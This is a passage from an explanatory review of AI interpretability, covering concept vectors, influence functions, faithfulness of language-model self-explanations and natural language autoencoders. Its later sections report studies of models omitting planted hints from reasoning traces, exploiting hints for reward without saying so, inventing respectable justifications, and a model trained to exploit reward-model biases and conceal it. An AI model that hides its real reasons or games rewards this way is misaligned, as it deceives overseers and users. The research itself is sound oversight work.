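Górski doubts that technical explanations can satisfy any of these rules when a company simply passes them on to consumers. In studies that Górski cites, people who saw LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations were unsure what to make of them. Lawyers, who are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, instead got passages of text with the influential fragments marked. Overall weights describe the model as a whole, so they can also miss what decided a particular case. Yet before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had accepted overall weights as sufficient.

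Górski proposes that lenders should justify their decisions by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the outcome. Judges are not expected to describe which of their neurons fired, but a Polish court that relies on an expert cannot justify its ruling merely by reporting that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

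This is persuasive about what an applicant needs to contest a refusal, since no counterfactual can show that it was fair to count the debt. But a justification can be plausible without being faithful. A lender could write a sound legal argument about the applicant's debt when the model had responded to a proxy for race, and the Court's phrase "actually applied" suggests that such an argument would not be enough. The applicant needs both a faithful account of what the model relied on and a reason why relying on it was acceptable.

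*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that explanations from XAI methods do not by themselves satisfy the GDPR's right to contest, and that companies should not treat them as an adequate effort to comply. It also questions whether organisations should automate decisions at all if they cannot give people enough support to contest them.

Other researchers try to match explanation methods to legal duties more precisely. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derive requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their properties fit the AI Act. The ranking can help a lender choose a method, but a high-scoring method can still produce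 the convenient counterfactual about a £45,000 income.

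## Explaining by concepts and by training examples

Grad-CAM can highlight a cat without identifying what about the cat mattered. Similarly, a high score for the word "Columbia", as in the earlier Llama example, does not show whether the model associated it with universities or with New York. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a photograph that a model labels "doctor". Someone may want to know whether the person's gender affected the label, but gender does not correspond to any particular pixel.

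Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people can learn from saliency maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

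### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues' alternative, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures whether a concept such as "striped" affects a class such as "zebra". It has five steps:

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, and some random photographs for contrast. Thirty pictures from an image search are sometimes enough.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations, which are the outputs of the units in one chosen layer. Each photograph becomes a list of numbers.
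3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the concept's activations from the random ones. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For each photograph x of a zebra, calculate S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, where h is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations. S(x) is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move towards "striped".
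5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two units. The striped photographs have average activations of (5, 4) and the random ones (2, 0). The simplest way to get a vector is to subtract the random average from the striped one, which gives (3, 4), and divide the result by its length, 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows S for four photographs of zebras. Its last column uses a slightly different vector, which another batch of random photographs might have produced.

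| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) | S with v = (0.38, 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.75** | **0.5** |

With the first vector, S is positive for three of the four photographs, so the score is 0.75. TCAV scores are global explanations. A score near 1 means the concept consistently favours the class, a score near 0 means it counts against the class, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

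In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used image classifiers, red mattered for fire engines, as expected, and the concept "female" mattered for aprons. They also tested a model for grading diabetic eye disease that often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. Aneurysms had a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate them with a more severe one. The doctor reviewing this result wanted to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for mild cases.

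### The test against random concepts

Step 3 produces a vector even if the "concept" photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a spurious finding that dots were important for zebras.

A single run can still give a misleading score. In the table, the second vector differs from the first by only 14 degrees, but this makes S negative for photograph B and lowers the TCAV score to 0.5. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, attribute this instability to the score using only the sign of S and not its size, and they replace the count with a smooth function. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that using ten times as many random photographs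 reduces the variance of the vector about tenfold. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as more are added, because of borderline cases like B. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over many runs, with a modest number of random photographs in each.

### Correlated and badly chosen concepts

The random test catches meaningless vectors but misses those that represent something other than their label. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The "red" vector also pointed partly towards "triangle".

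Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found this problem in a skin-cancer classifier. They added a microscope-lens effect to some test images, mostly of melanomas. The effect was absent from the training images, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it, yet methods based on concept vectors rated it as important. Their method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and assigns the importance they share to the strongest contributor. It gave the effect less than 1% of the importance. ICON can only name concepts that the auditor has listed, though it reports how much the list leaves unexplained.

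A concept's vector also depends on the photographs used to make it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, made two vectors for each of 32 concepts in one network, each from a different image collection. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Both vectors usually detected the concept well within their own collection, so good accuracy there does not show that a vector captures the concept in general.

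When Nicolson and colleagues studied a melanoma classifier using random images as the contrast, the vectors for medical features were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But the vectors for regular and irregular blood-vessel structures, which should be opposites, then resembled each other more than they resembled those for other concepts. They concluded that the resulting scores were uninterpretable. They also found that a concept sometimes counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, so they advise testing several layers.

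A concept can also be an implausible step in the model's computation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a "bathroom" prediction explained by toilets, showers and bathtubs. All three were harder for a network to learn to recognise than bathrooms, so it is doubtful that the network identified a toilet first and inferred the bathroom from it.

### Similar cases and prototypes

An explanation can show examples instead of naming a concept. The simplest kind shows an input's nearest neighbours, the training examples with the most similar features or activations. A prototype is an example chosen as typical of a group, such as all the applicants a lender refuses, so a few prototypes can serve as a global explanation. MMD-critic, a method from 2016, adds "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent poorly.

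Suppose the lender shows the refused applicant five similar people it also refused. If all five had high debt and low income, the applicant cannot tell whether the lender objects to the debt, the income or only the combination. The lender would do better to show one refused person who had only high debt and another who had only low income.

Training examples that resemble an input may also have had little to do with how the model learned. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reports two effects that nearest neighbours would not have revealed. In a classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, some of the training 7s lowered its confidence that a new 7 was a 7, because the model treated them as very different from the new one. In another test, a photograph of a dog was among the training images that most helped a network recognise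 a fish.

### Influence functions

A developer could measure a training example's effect by removing it and retraining the model, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang instead adapted influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s, to estimate the effect from the trained model:

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f is the output to be explained, z is the training example, n is the number of training examples and L(z) is the model's error on z. Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights:

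- ∇L(z) describes how strongly z pulls on each weight.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions that the other examples barely constrain.
- ∇f converts the change in the weights into a change in the output.

For example, suppose a lender predicts the same risk of default, θ, for everybody. Of its ten past borrowers, two defaulted (y = 1) and eight repaid (y = 0). With the error ½(θ − y)², the best prediction is the average, θ = 0.2. For one of the defaulters, ∇L = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both H and ∇f are 1, so removing this person should change θ by about −0.8/10 = −0.08, to 0.12. Retraining on the other nine borrowers gives 1/9, or about 0.111. The estimate is slightly off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the defaulter's weight. With 200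 defaulters among 1,000 borrowers, it would be off by less than a millionth.

Koh and Liang used the method to find a fault they had planted in a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed most of the young children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when the method was applied to one of the misclassified children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

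### How accurate the estimates are for deep networks

The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so nobody can calculate its inverse directly. Researchers approximate it instead. GradSim leaves the Hessian out and compares gradients. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from correlations among gradients, and K-FAC breaks each layer's part into smaller matrices.

The formula also assumes that the weights have a single best setting and that training has reached it. Deep networks have many good settings, and developers often stop training early. Koh and Liang added a "damping" term to H so that the calculation would still work. On a small image network with 2,616 weights, their estimates correlated at 0.86 with the real effects of removing examples and training further. Other researchers later found much poorer agreement when they retrained networks.

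Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence estimates poorly predict the effect of retraining from scratch, and that errors in the calculation do not explain most of the gap. The estimates are much better at predicting how the existing model would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions about the same. That may be enough for finding mislabelled data, but it does not show that the model would have answered differently if it had never seen the example.

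In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid these approximations by differentiating backwards through the whole training run. They keep the initial weights and the order of the data fixed, so only the choice of data can change the result, and they predict the effects of removing data almost exactly. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation covers every possible subset of the data for a given output. But *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe, because the method needs training to respond smoothly to changes in the data. The method also requires retracing the training run, which an outsider can't do, and it is hard to scale to many outputs.

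For language models, the evidence is mixed. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. They trained one model on the full text and another on what remained, and studied cases that only the first model got right. The removed sentences should explain those successes, so a good method should rank them as influential.

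| What the model had learned | Largest share of the removed kind among the ten most influential sentences |
|---|---|
| "There are few…" but not "There are all…" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on general text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

A keyword search, which uses no information about the model, found the right sentences for "himself" every time. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These sentences may still have had an effect, since frequent mentions can make a name a more likely answer. Sindlinger and colleagues used models much smaller than today's leading ones and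 trained each only once. But the problem also appeared in earlier research on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, where the 500 most influential documents included one that supported the fact in only 30–55% of cases.

A training sentence can influence a model without looking relevant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that removing influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical pattern they were studying reduced the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Different kinds of attribution method can also identify different data as influential, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make.

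### What the reader has to supply

Concepts work as explanations only if the person who chooses them, the reader and the network categorize things in roughly the same way. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, so the vector probably captured suits more than running a company. TCAV also cannot find a concept that nobody thought to test, and researchers try to get around this by generating free-text descriptions of activations. Long lists of concepts are hard to use too, and most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants wanted no more than 32. Raters in Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues' *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* preferred saliency maps to concepts.

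Examples don't require a shared vocabulary, but readers must work out what the examples have in common. In the hospital case, someone looking at the records of four influential patients would have to notice that all four were children and ignore whatever else they shared. Koh and Liang made this easier by also estimating how changing each feature of those patients would affect the prediction. They found that the feature for being a child contributed substantially to the patients' influence.

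## Language models explaining their own answers

Readers have to infer the reason for an output from a saliency map or a set of training examples, whereas a language model can state a reason in a sentence. But the model generates that sentence like all its other text, by repeatedly choosing a probable next token. Nothing in this process checks the explanation against the computation that produced the answer.

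### Traces, summaries and justifications

People treat several sorts of text from a language model as its explanation:

- **Reasoning trace:** the text a model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought. The model reads the trace as it goes along, so the trace can affect the answer.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace that a company shows to users instead of the original. Often a second model writes it.
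- **Justification:** an account that the model writes after its answer, usually because somebody asked for one.

Suppose a language model rejects a loan applicant after writing a long reasoning trace about debt and income. The applicant's postcode may have affected both the trace and the decision without being mentioned in either. The trace would then omit a cause of the decision, even if every step in it influenced the decision too.

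A network does much of its computation between tokens, where none of it appears as text. A model's reasoning trace therefore reveals less when the model depends on it less. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without a trace than earlier models could, and that its traces are substantially less useful for monitoring.

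A summary can lose information that the trace contained, and outsiders usually can't check whether it did, because companies rarely publish the traces of closed models. Davies and Bearman accept that companies have some good reasons to withhold them, since competitors could train their own models on the traces, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information.

Justifications are the least tied to the computation that produced the answer, because the model writes them after answering. The network may still have access to its earlier internal activity, but ordinary training does little to make it report that activity accurately.

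Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, compared reasoning traces with justifications by inserting sentences into the traces of three open-weight models. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted a first-person sentence telling the model to leave Einstein out, either because he was human and "I hate human" or for a milder reason. The traces clearly affected the answers, since with the hateful reason the expected item appeared in only 8% of the lists from each of two Qwen models and 26% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

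Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the hateful reason in 1–18% of cases and the milder one in 14–71%. Otherwise they typically invented a respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of fields. The researchers seem to have asked this even when the item had stayed on the list, so the true disclosure rates are probably higher. But this could not have affected the rates much for the smallest model, which nearly always dropped the item.

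### Planting a hint

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons from its weights, but they can plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. In one version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt with multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models followed the pattern but generally gave other reasons for their answers.

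In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate candour. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

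Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, using hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models changed their answer to match the hint 10,276 times. A language model acting as judge found that 70% of the traces in these cases acknowledged the hint, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also mattered:

| What the hint says | Traces that acknowledged it |
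|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, and the model itself may have changed. The rates also depend on the judge. A second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 83%. It gave Qwen3.5-27B a rate of 99%, compared with 68% from the first judge.

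A user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning trace. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. That interpretation may be too strong, because the prompt only told the models to select an answer, and a short reply leaves little room for reasons.

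The newest test replaces exam hints with information about the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received signs of the user's preference, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. These signs came either in the user's message or from a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails.

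In this test, a trace counted as disclosure only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the preference was not enough. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help.

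Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance, although Gema and colleagues used only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. The result matters for agents because they get much of their information through tools.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

A planted hint tests whether a model mentions one influence that a researcher chose. The test is uninformative when the model ignores the hint, and newer models increasingly ignore the older kinds. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, uses counterfactual simulation to test ordinary explanations instead. A model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, gives one of two possible answers and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer to a counterfactual, which is usually another real case from the same dataset that differs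 in one or two features. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used five models as predictors, some of which were also among the 18. They drew 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals equally from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

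A plain simulation gain is hard to compare between models, because a model that is already easy to predict leaves less room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so

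NSG = 9.55 / 27.50 ≈ 0.35

On balance, the explanations therefore removed about a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The subject mattered more than model size. NSG averaged 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped more than the raw traces, perhaps because the traces were over five times as long.

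In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though some of the predictors might have been wrong without them.

In one example, a self-driving car with no brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path "is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

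The stated principle has nothing to do with gender, so anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so chance may have contributed, but neither explanation mentioned gender as a possible reason.

In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the counterfactual changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their race, sex or age. The misleading explanations therefore do not seem to be part of a general tendency to hide the influence of sensitive characteristics. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

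### Why better predictions are not enough

An explanation that improves predictions contains information about the model's criteria, but it does not necessarily give the cause of the answer. As in Rudin's example of race, a false reason can predict well if it correlates with the real one. Using real cases makes the counterfactuals realistic, but it also preserves some of these correlations.

Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. All the predictors were language models, so people might gain more or less than either group.

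To find out how much it matters which model writes an explanation, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family for this comparison.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
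| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was consistently better, but another model's gave 88–95% of the benefit, so most of the information was about how language models in general would judge such a case. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, found something similar when they gave several models the same trace for a medical calculation, with any stated answer removed. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of it was on wrong answers. A trace can lead models to a conclusion without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it.

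The tasks were also narrow. Each had two possible answers, and six of the seven datasets were tables turned into sentences. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested had NSGs of only 9% and 3%. The models also had no obvious incentive to mislead, so the results are weak evidence about a model that is trying to hide its reasons. They are still good evidence that self-explanations are informative, at least for classifying cases like these.

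### Whether models have privileged self-knowledge

A model's small advantage in explaining itself might come from privileged access to its own workings. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the standard that a model with such access should report on its own state better than another model with the same outside information. For example, it should be better at judging how much randomness went into choosing the words of a sentence it has just written.

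Mayne and colleagues regard the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence of such access. Some of the advantage may come from the model's reasoning trace, which the other models couldn't see. The Gemma 3 models don't write separate traces and still had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest.

Other evidence in favour comes from training models to describe themselves. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it, and the first model did better. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, which are hard for an outsider to guess, and the models then reported the weights accurately. But in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training,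 rather than observing their own computation as it happened.

Binder's result also has a simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Lindsey, describes research finding that models are better at predicting other models the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself. The same could be true of self-explanations. A model that processes a patient's record again will tend to mention the symptoms it usually gives weight to, without inspecting how it reached its earlier answer.

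Lindsey ran a more direct test on Anthropic's Claude models, adding a pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed any tampering. The models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test on four open-weight models and added a control, in which the prompt pushed the model towards the concept but the researchers did not alter its internal activity. The models often reported tampering in the control too, so they may have detected something unusual without being able to tell where it came from. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models Lindsey used, which may do better.

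The strongest evidence against privileged self-knowledge concerns models' general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions perfectly tracked the real rates.

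| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The models' answers showed some knowledge of how AI systems behave but almost none specific to the models themselves. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Models working from a description estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

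These results are compatible with a small advantage in explaining single answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network may represent a property of an answer while computing that answer, so it could learn to report the property. No single computation represents how often the model gives in across a thousand conversations. A developer who wants to know that rate has to measure it, or use measurements of a similar model, because the model's own claim that it would stand firm is very weak evidence.

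## Translating a model's internal activations into text

Researchers can train a second model to describe a language model's internal activations in words, instead of relying on what the language model reports about itself. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer produces for each token as the model processes text. The description of an activation might be that the user seems to be Russian. It does not identify the circuits that produced the activation or those that use it next, so it offers only partial understanding.

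### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built each oracle from a copy of the model they wanted to study. They gave the copy a question along with placeholder tokens, and added the activations to its internal activity at the placeholders. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions the studied model had received, such as to act like a pirate. Others were about whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before or after the activation.

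The next test of the oracles used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Its training data had included no activations from models with secrets.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers and do not express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model inferred that the user is Russian, the oracle may output "yes" because that answer is plausible. Training requires questions with known answers, which are hardest to get for the hidden states that interest auditors most.

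### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, introduced them in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA works in four steps:

1. Take an activation h from one layer of the target model, often about two-thirds of the way through.
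2. Give h to the verbalizer, a model that starts as a copy of the target. It receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the reconstructor. This is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, and it turns the text into an estimated activation ĥ.
4. Adjust the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

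The training minimises the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

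The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs separate words, which training cannot shift by small amounts. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained both parts on these guesses, a stage called the warm start, which gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips.

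### What the training does not reward

The loss does not depend on whether the description is readable or true, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the style it sets keep the descriptions in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. This barely affected the reconstructions, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

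Readable descriptions can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose a lender's language model reads an application and the verbalizer writes, "An applicant with high debt. The model is refusing because of the debt." The first sentence may be enough to rebuild the activation, and the second could be false without affecting the reconstruction score much, since the reconstructor only has to produce numbers close to the original activation.

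Šekrst and Geld say the proper way to test such a claim is to change the activation and see whether the model's output changes as the description implies.

### A rhyme, a reward and a fault in the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned rabbits repeatedly, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The edit succeeded in about half of attempts. The most common new endings were "mouse" and "house", though some of the new lines were odd.

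The edit had inserted the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the activation affects the choice, but note that it could represent the instructions rather than a belief about rewards. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

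NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language, and they found examples of this when they searched the data.

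The faulty data confirms the hypothesis, but the NLA may not have been necessary to reach it. In a later paper, *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) told two older Claude models about the language switching and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 listed the translation fault among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times out of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answer, which may have helped the models. Still, asking a chatbot for five guesses requires far fewer resources than training an NLA.

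### An auditing test

The team's most demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases in these models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to discover that Haiku knew its odd habits exploited these biases.

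Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when they had an NLA and in less than 3% when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, although most attempts with an NLA still failed.

Two details of the test limit what the result shows. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already found activity related to reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictional study, and what it said about the study may have come from those weights as well as from the activation. That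 doesn't matter much to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what that particular activation contained.

The NLA did not help auditors find significantly more odd habits. It also gave no benefit when they could search only the early training data, because they quickly found the fictional documents by searching for terms such as "reward model".

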